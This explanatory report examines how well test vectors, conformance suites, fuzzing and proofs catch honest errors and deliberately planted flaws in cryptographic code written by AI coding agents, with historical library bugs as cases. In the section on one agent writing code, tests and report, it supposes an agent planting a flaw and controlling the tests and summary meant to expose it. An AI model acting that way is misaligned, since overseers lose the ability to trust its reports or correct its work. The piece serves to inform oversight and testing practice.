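# Can tests catch the errors and planted flaws in security-critical code written by AI agents?

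## What does it mean to check an AI agent's code against a specification?

A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human help. People now give such agents a *specification*, the document that sets out what a program must do, and get back a program. If the specification is a cryptographic standard, a mistake in the program can expose everyone who relies on it, so someone has to check that the program does what the standard requires. They mostly do this by running tests, which are quick and which anyone can repeat. But tests cover only the inputs that a person or the agent itself chose to try.

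### From a standard to a program

An agent given a standard to implement works much as a human programmer would. It reads the text and the pseudocode, writes a first version, compiles it, runs it on some inputs, reads the error messages and edits the code. It repeats this until its checks pass or it runs out of time or steps.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes an experimental version of ML-DSA for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. ML-DSA is a digital-signature standard that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised in 2024 to withstand attack by quantum computers. It defines 49 algorithms. An agent wrote the code, with instructions to follow the standard for correctness, an existing C program for the interface and low-level choices, and some related code for consistency with the rest of the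 library. The researchers then made the code faster, and the result passed SymCrypt's existing tests.

The older code was there because a standard leaves many details open. Alquwayfili (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Migrate to Post-Quantum Cryptography?*, points out that an application using ML-DSA must also define its own interface and the data formats that other software will read. So "the specification" is often a public standard plus a written contract covering these details, and code can satisfy one while breaking the other.

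Code is *security-critical* when a flaw in it could let an attacker do what the system exists to prevent. An example is the part of a web browser that checks a site's identity. The site sends a chain of signed certificates, and the browser must validate the signatures before it trusts the connection. *Signature Placement in Post-Quantum TLS Certificate Hierarchies* (2026) explains that NIST's new signature standards are meant for this job, among others. Code is *safety-critical* when its failure could injure or kill people, with or without an attacker. An example is the software that sets the flow rate of a hospital infusion pump, where a mistake in the units could deliver many times the intended dose.

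The two overlap, but they require different testing. The pump's inputs come from nurses and sensors, so a tester can find out roughly what those inputs look like. An attacker, however, can deliberately choose an input that no honest user would send.

### A program that verifies signatures

A digital signature is a string of bytes that the holder of a private key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature using a *verifier*, a program that takes the public key, the message and the signature and returns "accept" or "reject". Suppose a laptop installs a software update only if its verifier accepts the manufacturer's signature on the file.

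This verifier can go wrong in two ways. If it rejects a good signature, a genuine update fails to install, customers complain, and the manufacturer probably hears about it within days. If it accepts a bad signature, every genuine update still installs as before. Only someone who tries a forged update will find the error, and that person has no reason to report it.

A verifier that always answers "accept" would work correctly for every honest user, but it would also accept every forgery. An ML-DSA signature at the smallest standard size is 2,420 bytes long, so there are $2^{19360}$ possible byte strings for any one key and message, and a correct verifier rejects almost all of them. A more plausible faulty verifier omits one of several checks, so it still rejects nearly every forgery but accepts signatures malformed in one particular way. *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues,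 2026) reports a flaw of this kind in a hardware verifier that had passed all its known-answer tests.

A third outcome is that the verifier may crash or be unable to parse the file. Alquwayfili's contract for a file-signing program requires one exit code for an invalid signature and a different one for malformed input. The study's checker looks for crashes and timeouts first, because a test that checks only whether a forged signature was accepted would count a crash as a correct rejection.

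### The tools for checking it

Every test needs an *oracle*, a way to determine whether an output is correct. For the laptop's verifier, the oracle could be a list of known answers, a second verifier that is already trusted, or a stated property, such as "a signature that the signer has just made must verify".

A *test vector* is a fixed input published with its correct output or verdict. For the verifier, it would be a public key, a message, a signature and the word "valid" or "invalid". A *known-answer test* runs the verifier on the key, message and signature and compares its output with the published verdict. A *conformance suite* is a collection of tests meant to show that an implementation follows a specification. A suite for the verifier would contain many vectors and should test every rule in the standard about when to accept a signature.

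Some of these tests are *negative tests*, whose input is invalid and must be rejected. For example, a test can change one letter of a signed message and keep the old signature, which the verifier must then reject. The one-line verifier passes every test in a suite without negative tests but fails any negative test. A suite needs several kinds of negative test, because code can break one rule in the standard while following the others. Alquwayfili's checker modifies the message, substitutes another key, corrupts the signature, cuts it short and supplies unreadable keys. It also alters or removes the *context*, a short label that ML-DSA lets an application bind into each signature so that a signature made for one purpose will not be accepted for another.

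*Differential testing* does without published answers. The tester runs the same input through several implementations and investigates every disagreement: if one verifier accepts a signature and another rejects it, at least one of them is wrong, or else the standard is ambiguous. Signing needs a little more care than verifying. ML-DSA allows randomised signing, so two correct signers can produce different bytes for the same message, and comparing those bytes would raise false alarms. Alquwayfili gets round this by crossing the programs over. Let $A$ be the program under test and $B$ an independent one, with signing operations $S$, verifying operations $V$, public keys $pk$, private keys $sk$, a message $m$ and the required context $c^*$. Then both of these must hold, where 1 stands for "accept":

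$$V_B(pk_A, m, S_A(sk_A, m, c^*), c^*) = 1$$

$$V_A(pk_B, m, S_B(sk_B, m, c^*), c^*) = 1$$

$A$ and $B$ must each accept what the other signs. The method cannot detect a *common-mode failure*, in which several implementations fail on the same input. If two verifiers accept the same forgery, their results agree, so the tester sees no discrepancy to investigate.

*Fuzzing* means testing with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. A fuzzer could feed the verifier millions of byte strings in place of signatures and stop at any crash or any "accept". Most purely random strings will have the wrong length and fail the first check, so fuzzers commonly start from valid inputs and alter them.

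One way to measure how good the tests are is to make small, deliberate changes to the program and see whether the tests detect them. A *mutant* is a copy of the code with one such change. In the verifier, a mutant might have "less than or equal to" where the original has "less than" in the check on a number's size. The *kill rate* is the share of mutants on which at least one test fails. If a tester makes 50 mutants of the verifier and the suite fails on 40 of them, the kill rate is 80%. Each of the ten remaining mutants shows an error that the tests would miss, unless its change makes no difference to what the program does.

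*Formal verification* uses a machine-checked proof, rather than examples, to show that code meets a stated property on every input the proof covers. For the verifier, the property could be that it accepts any given key, message and byte string exactly when the standard's algorithm does. The SymCrypt work includes both proofs and tests of its agent-written ML-DSA code.

All of these except formal verification judge a program by what it does on particular inputs, usually by its output alone. They don't reveal a *side channel*, a way for information to leak through timing, power use or other effects outside the output. Missing a side channel is serious in a signer, which holds the private key, but less so in a verifier, which handles mostly public data and has little to leak.

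### Honest errors and planted flaws

An *honest error* is a flaw that nobody intended. For example, the agent may misread a bound in the standard or forget that a list may be empty, so the verifier accepts something it should not. A *planted flaw* is one that an attacker, a model or an experimenter put into the code deliberately. The two can be identical line for line, but how the flaw came to be where it is changes how much confidence a passed test justifies.

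Honest errors arise without regard to the tests, so the tests will catch some and miss others. A tester who knows where programmers tend to slip can catch more of them. But somebody planting a flaw may know the tests, since published vectors are public, and would have reason to choose a flaw that passes them. A clean run on a public suite is therefore decent evidence that the laptop's verifier is free of common blunders, but much weaker evidence that nobody has tampered with it. A kill rate calls for the same caution because it measures how well the tests catch changes made by a mechanical rule, not changes chosen by a saboteur.

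### Why overseers lean on tests

An overseer who could read and understand every line of code would need tests less, but that is becoming hard to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code going into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity. Google (2026) put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in April, all of it approved by engineers. These figures are AI developers' reports about themselves and don't show how much code AI writes in other fields, such as medical devices.

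AI agents are also working unaided for longer, although estimates of how long vary widely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, close to the most that METR's tasks could then measure. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities of public models were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Figures from real work are lower. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks and 35% of four-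 to eight-hour ones without human intervention. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do on messy real tasks.

The dispute matters less for security-critical code than it might seem, because a verifier that is right half the time is useless whichever side is correct. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no horizon for 99% success, explaining that measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It also notes that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole than when an algorithm scores it, so work that passes an automatic check is fairly often not good.

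Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it. A test suite runs at the same speed whoever wrote the program, and a manager can act on its result without knowing any cryptography. This makes it tempting to rely on tests instead of reading the code.

### When one agent writes the code, the tests and the report

Tests are most convincing when someone other than the programmer writes them. An agent working alone often writes the program, then the tests, then a summary for the human in charge. If it has misread a rule in the signature standard, it builds the same misreading into both the verifier and the tests' expected answers, so the tests pass. The agent then truthfully reports in its summary that all tests pass. The overseer sees that the program, tests and summary agree, but they agree because they all rest on the same misreading.

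This happened in Alquwayfili's experiment, where agents had to convert a small file-signing program from RSA, an older signature method, to ML-DSA. In two recorded attempts, the converted program saved its keys in a faulty format and read them back with a loader that had the matching fault. It could sign files and verify its own signatures, but OpenSSL, a widely used independent cryptographic library, could not read the keys.

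Across 160 attempts with smaller models run on the researcher's own machines, 52 final programs could verify their own signatures, and 12 of those 52 failed the external requirements. Eleven of the 12 came from two models that never met the full contract. Another model, when it had enough working memory, produced 36 programs that passed the local check of verifying their own signatures, and all 36 passed every other check too. Alquwayfili also ran four trials with much stronger agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and these passed all 40 checks each time. Better models evidently make fewer mistakes of this kind on a task of this size, though four trials can't rule out a considerable failure rate. Unreadable keys are also easy to notice, because the first outside user would run into the problem. Alquwayfili notes that such errors need not be exploitable.

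All the agents in this experiment could check their code using the written contract and a copy of OpenSSL, and half could also call a purpose-built checker that reported what was wrong. The checker did not raise the completion rate in any comparison. Some agents did not fix the faults it reported, and others called it only after their program was already correct.

Having a second agent review the code helps somewhat. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But Park and colleagues warn that when the design, tests and reviews all come from one workflow, they can share blind spots. Planted flaws are a worse problem, because an agent trying to keep one hidden would also control the tests meant to find it and the report of their results. An overseer who cannot read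 the code therefore needs at least one oracle that the agent did not write. The easiest to obtain is usually the set of answers published with the standard.

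## What do published test vectors and conformance suites cover?

Published test vectors for cryptographic code come mainly from two sources. NIST runs a server that generates test cases on request and checks the responses. Project Wycheproof is a free collection of tricky inputs that cryptographers compiled from known attacks.

### How NIST's server tests a program

NIST and the Canadian government set up the Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program in 1995. At first, all the testing took place in laboratories. *Point Intervention* (Gridin and Michalas, 2024) reports that this was too slow for the industry and that human involvement led to mistakes. NIST therefore designed the Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol (ACVP), which lets a server and the program under test exchange test cases and answers as structured text.

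NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* describes a process in which the implementer first registers what the code supports. For the laptop's signature verifier, this would include the ML-DSA key sizes and the range of message lengths. The server then generates matching test cases and sends the public keys, messages and signatures without the answers. The implementer runs the verifier on these inputs and returns its verdicts for the server to check. ACVP, the protocol for this exchange, leaves the content of the tests to separate documents for the different families of algorithms (Fussell, 2024, *ACVP Protocol*).

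NIST describes the testing as "entirely black-box", meaning that NIST never receives the program. The server generates cases for each session, so a program can't pass by storing the answers from an old file. But the server receives only the replies and can't verify which program computed them. Official certificates therefore require an accredited laboratory, and only accredited laboratories can use the production server. Anyone can use the free demonstration server, but then the overseer has to trust whoever ran the session, and that may be the agent that wrote the code.

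The server also sends no cases for optional features that an implementer leaves out of the registration. For example, Park and colleagues' agent-built hardware verifier could run only some of the ACVP cases.

### The main types of test

Hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short digest, are the simplest algorithms to test. *ACVP Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA) JSON Specification* (Celi, 2026) defines three types of test for the SHA-1 and SHA-2 families. In one of these, the *functional test*, the program hashes random messages that fill one block, several blocks or part of a block. This checks that the program splits messages into blocks and pads the last one correctly.

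A *Monte Carlo test* starts from a single seed and feeds the program's own output back into it. Write $H$ for the hash function and $\|$ for joining strings end to end, and let $D_{-2}$, $D_{-1}$ and $D_0$ all equal the seed. The program then computes

$$D_i = H(D_{i-3}\,\|\,D_{i-2}\,\|\,D_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 1000$$

In each of 100 rounds, the implementation being tested reports only $D_{1000}$, which becomes the seed for the next round. The server can check 100,000 hashes by comparing 100 answers, because one wrong digest makes all the later ones wrong. Celi adds that long runs can also reveal memory leaks. However, the standard version of the test varies only the contents of the messages and always uses the same length, which is 96 bytes for SHA-256.

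Ordinary test cases for these hash functions stop at 65,536 bits (8 KiB), so they can miss bugs that only longer inputs trigger. Mouha and Celi (2020), in *Extending NIST's CAVP Testing of Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*, found that 11 of the 12 hash functions in Apple's CoreCrypto library, which had passed validation, went into an infinite loop on inputs of about 4 GiB or more. In response, they introduced the *large-data test*, in which the server sends a short string and the program repeats it to build a message of 1, 2, 4 or 8 GiB. The test is optional, and the implementer chooses which of these sizes to use. The sample registration in Celi's document specifies 1 and 2 GiB, which are too short to trigger Apple's bug.

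For SHA-3, a newer family, Celi (2026), in *ACVP SHA3*, adds a fourth type of test that varies the length of the output.

Signature verifiers also need negative tests. In *ACVP ML-DSA JSON Specification* (Celi, 2026), the server takes a valid signature and changes either the message or one of the three parts of the signature. The server must send at least three cases for each of these four changes, plus three with nothing changed. A minimal set therefore has 15 cases, and the verifier must reject 12 of them.

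These cases can still miss a verifier that omits a single check. An ML-DSA signature includes a list of numbers called $z$. The verifier must check that none of them is too large. It must also use $z$ to recompute another part of the signature, the commitment, and check that the result matches. If the server alters some bytes of $z$, the recomputed commitment will almost certainly not match, so the verifier rejects the signature even if it lacks the size check. Testing the size check on its own requires a signature that is correct in every other respect. GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa* describes a real case of this error, in which a library accepted signatures with $z$ above the permitted maximum.

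### What a certificate states

When a program passes the tests at a laboratory, NIST adds it to a public list that gives the vendor, implementation, operating environment, date and algorithm details. By March 2026, NIST had validated 81 implementations of ML-DSA, 91 of ML-KEM (a standard for agreeing on a shared secret key) and 33 of SLH-DSA (another signature standard) (Regenscheid, 2026).

An entry on the list means that the implementation, on the platform tested, gave correct answers to the server's test cases for the features its maker declared. It doesn't mean that NIST examined the code, and it doesn't cover a later version or a build for another processor, which may run different instructions. NIST requires algorithm validation as one step towards meeting FIPS 140, the US government's standard for complete cryptographic modules, but warns that it is not enough by itself. NIST's *CAVP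 Testing* notes that using the downloadable sample vectors does not replace validation.

A test server can also mark answers incorrectly. In April 2026, NIST (2026) corrected its server's handling of HMAC, a method of computing authentication tags. The server had been accepting tags longer than the requested length if the full value was correct, so a program that returned overlong tags could have passed.

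### Project Wycheproof

NIST's server mostly draws random cases from the range that the implementer declares. Wycheproof instead uses inputs on which earlier programs had failed. *Project Wycheproof* (Bleichenbacher and Duong, 2016) explains that Google's cryptographers surveyed the literature and turned most known attacks into tests. At launch, the project had more than 80 test cases, which had uncovered more than 40 security bugs. Some of these bugs allowed the cryptographers to recover private keys from widely used libraries.

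Wycheproof's developers wrote that passing its tests "does not imply that the library is secure", only that it resists the attacks that Wycheproof tries to detect. Their count of bugs shows that the libraries of 2016 contained many known mistakes, but not how many unknown ones remained after the fixes.

Each test vector is labelled *valid*, *invalid* or *acceptable*. A correct program must accept valid cases and reject invalid ones, but may do either with acceptable ones. docs.rs' *Enum wycheproof::TestResult* gives the example of a valid signature made with a weak hash function, which a program might reasonably refuse as a matter of policy. Testers must therefore decide how to treat acceptable cases. In BoringSSL's *Handle "acceptable" Wycheproof inputs unambiguously*, the developers of Google's cryptographic library chose to treat them as invalid by default, with exceptions based on the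 flags that explain each case.

A volunteer project called C2SP now maintains the vectors. It has dropped the programs that ran them against particular libraries, because those tests found flaws only after developers had committed the code, and sometimes after they had released it. Developers now write their own code to connect the vectors to their library, and run them whenever they change something. If a coding agent writes the connecting code, an overseer has to check that too. If that code skips the cases that fail, or counts every "acceptable" case as a pass, the report will make the program look better than it is.

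### Two flaws in the elliptic library

Trail of Bits' *We found cryptography bugs in the elliptic library using Wycheproof* reports five vulnerabilities in elliptic, a JavaScript library with more than 10 million downloads a week that almost 3,000 projects use. An intern at Trail of Bits, a security company, found them in July 2024 by running Wycheproof's vectors against the library and studying the failures. Three were minor parsing errors. Of the two serious flaws, one made the library accept signatures that it should have rejected, and the other made it reject valid signatures.

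The first was in EdDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. An EdDSA signature consists of a point $R$ and a whole number $s$, and the verifier multiplies a fixed point $B$ on the curve by $s$. The curve has a number $n$, called the order of $B$, for which $nB$ is zero. It follows that

$$(s+n)B = sB + nB = sB$$

so $s$ and $s+n$ give the same result. The standard prevents this ambiguity by requiring $0 \le s < n$, but elliptic never made the check. Anyone who had seen a valid signature could turn it into a different string of bytes that elliptic also accepted for the same message. They could not sign a new message this way. The harm arises in systems whose participants must all agree on which messages are valid, because correct programs would reject the altered signature while users of elliptic accepted it.

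A round-trip test, which signs a message and then verifies the result, could not reveal this flaw. A working signer always produces an $s$ below $n$, so the missing check would have had nothing to reject. Corrupting signatures at random would hardly have helped either, because a random change to $s$ is almost never a multiple of $n$. The equation then fails, and the verifier correctly rejects the signature. To catch the flaw, someone had to know the range rule and build an input that broke only that rule.

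The second flaw was in elliptic's implementation of ECDSA, an older scheme. Before verifying a signature, the program must shorten the message's hash to the bit length of the curve's order by keeping the leftmost bits. In the failing case, the order had 192 bits and the hash 256, so the program should have dropped the last $256-192=64$ bits. But elliptic first converted the hash to a number, which removed any leading zeros. The Wycheproof test used a message whose hash begins with four zero bytes, so elliptic measured the hash as 224 bits long, dropped only $224-192=32$ bits, and rejected a valid signature.

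Trail of Bits puts the chance of this at $2^{-32}$, the chance that a hash begins with four zero bytes. The code printed in its post appears to fail more often. About one hash in 256 begins with a zero byte, and even one such byte shortens the measured length by eight bits, so the hash is truncated incorrectly. A round-trip test would miss the error however many times it ran, because Elliptic's signer truncated the hash with the same faulty routine as its verifier. Only a signature from another source could expose the error, just as OpenSSL was needed to expose the faulty keys in Alquwayfili's experiment.

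The maintainers merged a fix for the EdDSA flaw on the day they heard about it. They did not respond about the ECDSA flaw, and Trail of Bits reported that it was still unfixed at publication. NIST's *ACVP-Server v1.1.0.39* (2025) later added sample ECDSA cases aimed at a similar mistake. These cases use deliberately small private keys, which a program gets wrong unless it pads them with zeros to the proper length.

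### Fuzzing to improve the vectors

Gridin and Michalas took a different approach to finding inputs that nobody had thought to list. They tested NSS, the cryptographic library in Mozilla's Firefox browser, and Mozilla paid for part of the work. NSS was already well tested. After every change, its developers ran Wycheproof's vectors and only a few from NIST for each algorithm (8 for SHA-2 and 21 for ECDSA).

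The researchers got a fuzzer past the library's early checks by finding which lines of code it failed to reach, identifying the condition that blocked it, and adding a rule to help it pass. For instance, one signature method uses a random string called a salt, and the code rejects a salt that is too long. They had the fuzzer keep the salt short in some cases and leave its length unrestricted in others. The fuzzer then reached decryption and signature-checking code it had missed before, and the tool saved the fuzzer's inputs as ACVP vectors that other libraries can use.

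Gridin and Michalas found seven issues and classed four as security-related. Mozilla accepted fixes for five, and the other two were failures to compile with a newer compiler. In one of the security bugs, code for RSA keys read the first byte of a number in the key before checking that the number had any bytes, so an empty number made the program read unrelated memory. A separate check protected existing software that used NSS by rejecting such small keys first, but it did not protect programs that called the RSA functions directly. The researchers blame insufficient coverage of abnormal inputs in the existing tests.

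The study covers one library and gives detailed coverage results only for RSA, so it doesn't show how many bugs the same method would find elsewhere. It does show that a library can pass both NIST's and Wycheproof's vectors and still have memory errors. The researchers also had to extend the ACVP format so that a signing test could supply its own private key, because the original format could not express the case that triggers the RSA bug.

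### Vectors for the post-quantum standards

ML-DSA and ML-KEM are the standards most likely to come up when an agent writes new cryptographic code, and their tests are still changing. NIST released the first tests for both in April 2024, based on drafts of the standards (*Releases*, 2024). That same month, Endignoux (2024) offered Wycheproof a harder set for ML-DSA in *Edge-case test vectors for ML-DSA / Dilithium*. The set included keys and signatures of the wrong length, badly encoded signatures, and values exactly at a limit or one step beyond it. Wycheproof now covers both standards.

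In January 2025 NIST (2025) extended its ML-DSA tests to the external signing interface, which includes the context label. Celi (2025) acknowledged in *ML-DSA and SLH-DSA External Interface Test Vectors* that, at that point, the server did not yet run all the signing tests in its specification. Most of the missing tests concerned a loop in the signing algorithm. An ML-DSA signer produces a candidate signature, checks it against up to four conditions, and starts again if it fails any of them. Some of these failures are so rare that random tests seldom trigger them, so a mistake in handling them can go unnoticed for a long time. In spring 2025 NIST added cases chosen to trigger each kind of failure, and others that force the signer to start again dozens of times.

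Some of the published examples didn't trigger all the failures NIST had said they would. In November 2025, *ACVP ML-DSA Specification Rejection Cases KATs* (Valsorda, 2025) recorded which failures each example triggered. The five examples for the smallest key size were fine. Of the ten for the two larger sizes, only one triggered every kind of failure possible at its size, and two triggered none. NIST confirmed the error within days and supplied replacements a week later. The expected signatures were correct, so every correct program passed and the results couldn't reveal the problem. A developer who relied on those examples would have believed that the tests covered code that was never run.

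In June 2025, NIST added ML-KEM tests that check whether a program recognises invalid keys (NIST, 2025). The server runs them only if the implementer registers for them. *ACVP ML-KEM JSON Specification* (Celi, 2026) also describes tests with an altered ciphertext, the message that carries the shared secret. A correct program must return a different key instead of reporting an error. The standard specifies that key exactly, so the server can check it like any other answer. In 2026, NIST added tests that supply a private key as a short seed from which the program rebuilds the full key. BoringSSL's *acvptool* now supports this format.

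### What input-output vectors cannot express

Some security properties of a cryptographic program do not appear in its inputs or outputs. Resistance to side channels is the clearest example, since two signers can return the same bytes but take different amounts of time.

Known-answer tests also can't check the quality of a program's random numbers. A signature that depends on fresh randomness has no single correct value, so the server supplies the random input along with the message. The answer can then be checked, but the test bypasses the program's own generator. A signing program whose generator always produced the same number would pass. To catch that flaw, a tester has to collect many outputs and look for patterns, or examine the generator itself.

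The tests also don't check whether a program keeps its stored keys secret. The ML-DSA and ML-KEM standards require programs to erase secret intermediate values after use, but Celi states that the server does not test this for either standard. A program could leave its private key in memory or write it to a log file and still return every answer correctly.

Memory errors are a partial exception, since a vector can include an input of unusual length, as Endignoux's do. But vectors test only the lengths that somebody chose. Celi's documents for both standards exclude signatures and public keys of the wrong length from NIST's tests, although an attacker can send them. A program may also read beyond the end of its input and still produce the right output, so Gridin and Michalas ran NSS with a tool that checks for improper memory access, in addition to looking at its results.

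Finally, vectors test a cryptographic function on its own, so they don't catch errors in the program that calls it. Elliptic, for instance, requires the caller to hash the message before verification. If the laptop's updater passes the wrong data to a correct verifier, or installs the file before checking the result, the verifier will still pass every published test.

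## Which human bugs survived testing, and why?

Running Wycheproof's test vectors against elliptic exposed its flaws. Other errors lasted for years in libraries that their developers tested constantly. In *Hard-to-Find Bugs in Public-Key Cryptographic Software*, Steinbach, Großschädl and Rønne collected 53 such errors from bug reports, mailing lists and revision histories. They call a bug hard to find if it reached a released version, could weaken security and escaped current testing techniques. Their six classes are lost carries in arithmetic, mishandled internal state, other departures from the specification, missing input checks, insecure parameters, and timing leaks.

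In this collection of bugs that escaped testing, a disproportionate share were in assembly code, which programmers write instruction by instruction for speed. Lost carries were among the most common bugs. Some bugs appeared only with a particular compiler or processor, so developers who tested on one machine never saw them. Because the collection includes only bugs that escaped, it can't show what share of all bugs testing catches.

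### Arithmetic that fails on rare inputs

Public-key cryptography uses whole numbers hundreds or thousands of bits long, but a processor usually handles only 32 or 64 bits at a time. A library therefore stores each number as a row of *words* and works through them in turn, carrying from one to the next as a person does when adding on paper. In the sum 9,999 + 1, the carry passes through every column. A carry passes through a 64-bit word in the same way only if all 64 bits are ones, which happens for one random word in $2^{64}$. Code that loses the carry only in that case gets almost every sum right.

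OpenSSL's routine for squaring large numbers had a carry bug for ten years. According to OpenSSL's advisory, reproduced in the security database Vulners, the chance of a wrong answer on a random input was 1 in $2^{64}$ on the one affected 32-bit platform and 1 in $2^{128}$ on affected 64-bit platforms, so ordinary random testing had practically no chance of finding the bug. The maintainers knew of no way to exploit it. On most platforms RSA used different code, and elsewhere an attacker either could not control when the error occurred or could not use it to reach a private key. But the maintainers said the exact impact was difficult to determine.

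The developers of libsecp256k1, which Bitcoin software uses for signatures, found the OpenSSL bug while checking their own library's arithmetic against OpenSSL's. They ran both libraries on ordinary random numbers and on random numbers formed to reach rare cases, such as numbers with long runs of ones or zeros. The two libraries disagreed on the square of one number, and OpenSSL's answer was wrong. OpenSSL disclosed the bug in January 2015. When a very similar mistake had turned up earlier in code for the signature scheme Ed25519, some people had said that only an audit, not randomised tests, could find such a bug.

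Steinbach and colleagues also think that comparing implementations is poorly suited to finding errors this rare. The squaring bug suggests that the choice of inputs matters more than the choice of method. Their own advice supports this, since they recommend drawing random inputs mostly from ranges prone to errors, such as values close to zero or to the prime number that the arithmetic is based on.

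Go's standard library had a carry bug in its code for P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, on 64-bit Intel and AMD processors. The bug gave a wrong result for about one random input in $2^{32}$. Cloudflare, which had contributed the code, reported the bug in 2017, little more than a year after the code was first released. Go's developers at first saw no obvious way to exploit it, but other researchers then showed that an attacker could use it to recover a private key from a service that kept using the same key.

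In an earlier case, Brumley, Barbosa, Page and Vercauteren published a 2012 attack on a bug in OpenSSL's modular reduction, the step that divides one number by another and keeps the remainder. The attack revealed a server's private key, and they argued that formal verification could have caught the bug.

A bug's rarity on random inputs is therefore a poor measure of its danger, because an attacker can look for the inputs that trigger it. Steinbach and colleagues propose judging a bug by how much control an attacker has over the inputs, how clearly the wrong result shows, and how many attempts an attack needs. By these criteria, Go's bug was far worse than OpenSSL's squaring bug, although Go's survived for a much shorter time.

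### Sizes and call patterns that nobody tried

Other bugs appear every time somebody uses the program in a particular way. They survive because the tests never use it in that way.

A program can pass a message to a hash function all at once or in pieces, and the digest must be the same either way. Passing it in pieces is often convenient. An EdDSA signature verifier, for example, hashes part of the signature, then the public key, then the message, and it uses less memory if it doesn't join them first.

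In January 2011 the designers of Keccak, the algorithm that became SHA-3, submitted their final code to NIST's competition for a new hash standard. It contained an error that nobody made public until October 2022, by which time Python and PHP had both adopted the code. The error occurred only when a program hashed a short piece of a message followed by a piece of almost 4 GiB. The code added the length of the new piece to the number of bytes already waiting, to check whether the total would overfill a block. It kept the sum in 32 bits, so a very large sum wrapped round to a small one. The code then acted as if the data would fit and wrote far past the end of its buffer. An attacker could use this to run their own program on the victim's computer, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored the flaw 9.8 out of 10.

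NIST's large-data test, which Mouha and Celi had introduced after finding the infinite loops in Apple's CoreCrypto, could not detect the SHA-3 error because it hashes its long message in a single call. Detecting the error requires a different sequence of calls, such as one byte followed by $2^{32}-1$ bytes. *How the SHA-3 Buffer Overflow Was Found using KLEE* (Mouha, 2024) reports that the large-data test did expose bugs in two other libraries, GnuPG's and NSS.

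Mouha (2023) found the overflow while applying formal methods to the code of the competition's five finalists. The tool, KLEE, runs a program with symbols in place of actual values and works out which values would make a stated property fail. Mouha ignored the content of the message and looked only at the counters that track its length. If $q$ is the amount of data left waiting in the buffer, then for any two lengths $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ the code should satisfy

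$$q\big(\text{add } \ell_1,\ \text{then add } \ell_2\big) = q\big(\text{add } \ell_1+\ell_2\big)$$

KLEE found a violation in the Keccak code within a second, and in each of the other faulty programs, including Apple's, within six seconds. It took between 10 seconds and 12 minutes to show that correct versions had no violation. However, Mouha measured the SHA-3 times for correct code with a block size of 128 bytes, which no function in the SHA-3 standard uses.

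The competition code had other errors. In *Finding Bugs in Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*, Mouha, Raunak and colleagues (2017) retested all 86 available reference implementations and found bugs in 41. The algorithms' own designers had submitted these implementations, and other developers often check their code against a reference implementation's output.

Their tests needed no published answers. One changed part of the message and checked that the digest changed. Another changed bits beyond the end of the message and checked that the digest stayed the same. A third compared hashing a message in pieces with hashing it whole. Every secure hash function should pass these tests, so the researchers could apply them to dozens of algorithms. They then used combinatorial methods to cut the number of test inputs by several orders of magnitude without detecting fewer faults.

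Every submitted implementation of BLAKE, one of the finalists, failed. If a program added less than one block of data and then exactly one block, the code left the first piece out of the hash. Anyone could then alter that piece without changing the digest, which a hash function is supposed to prevent. The bug dated from 2008 and went unnoticed for seven years. An ordinary known-answer test that supplies each message whole would never have triggered it.

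Years of attention from cryptographers did not reliably remove such errors. Mouha gives failure rates of 47% for the first round, 36% for the second and 40% for the final, although the last figure represents only two of the five finalists. Another finalist, Grøstl, had a bug from 2008 that Mouha first disclosed in 2023. It made the code lose one byte if 4 GiB of data followed, but only when the developer had compiled it with Clang. Even a tester who tried one byte and then 4 GiB would have missed the bug with another compiler.

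### Correct outputs from predictable secrets

Some bugs leave every output correct. In 2006 a developer working on Debian, a version of Linux, disabled two lines in Debian's copy of OpenSSL to silence warnings from a memory-checking tool. Those lines had fed unpredictable data into the random-number generator. Steinbach and colleagues report that the only remaining source of variation was the process number, which the operating system gives to each running program. That number had 15 bits, so for a given type of key and machine there were only $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ possible starting points, and an attacker could try them all.

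The keys were well formed. They signed and decrypted properly, and other libraries accepted them, so testing against another implementation would not have revealed the error. It lasted until May 2008, when another Debian developer noticed that the generator was predictable. Generating many thousands of keys in fresh runs and looking for repeats would have exposed it.

Sony made a similar mistake in signing software for its PlayStation 3 console. An ECDSA signer must choose a fresh secret number $k$ for every signature. With private key $d$, message hash $h$ and curve order $n$, the signature consists of a number $r$, which depends only on $k$, and

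$$s = k^{-1}(h + d\,r) \bmod n$$

Sony's software used the same $k$ repeatedly. Two signatures then gave two equations with only $k$ and $d$ unknown, so anybody could solve them for Sony's private key, $d$. In 2010 a group of hackers announced that they had done so, and console owners could then run unauthorised software. Verifying the signatures would not have exposed the flaw, because each signature was valid and a verifier tests each one separately.

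Checking for repeated values of $r$ would have been easy in Sony's case, since two signatures were enough. Weaker faults are harder to spot. If a programmer uses Java's ordinary random-number generator instead of its secure one, $k$ may not repeat for about $2^{48}$ signatures, although an attacker can exploit the generator's predictability much sooner. The fault can also be in the hardware. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, an instruction for obtaining random numbers returned zero too often under some conditions while still reporting success.

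### Missing checks that a negative test would have caught

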